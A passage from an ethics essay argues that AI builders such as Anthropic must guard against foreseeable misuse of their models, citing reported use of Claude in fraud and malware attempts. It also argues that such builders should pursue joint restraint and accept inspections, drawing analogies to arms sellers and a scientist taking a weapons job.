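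The builder also has to take care over the uses it can foresee, including ordinary ones. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute argues that Anthropic has concentrated too much on future catastrophes and too little on present harms. AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* mentions that people have used Claude in fraud schemes, in attempts to write malware and to steal Mexican government data. The better-builder argument doesn't cover these misuses if a rival's model would have been just as easy to misuse in the same ways, even if Anthropic is safer in other respects. Similarly, the engineer who writes phone-tracking software to add a record of searches should check that the police can't switch the record off and that somebody independent will read it.

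Finally, the builder should work towards joint restraint, since by its own account it is building only because others won't stop. Like Christensen's arms sellers, a company that enters the market gives up some of its power to persuade others to stay out, and it should use the influence it has gained to make up for this. It should offer to accept limits that would end its lead, and support inspections of its own laboratories before anyone forces it to. If George takes the weapons job in order to slow the research down, he should also help anyone with a real chance of getting the laboratory closed, even though he would then be out of work again.
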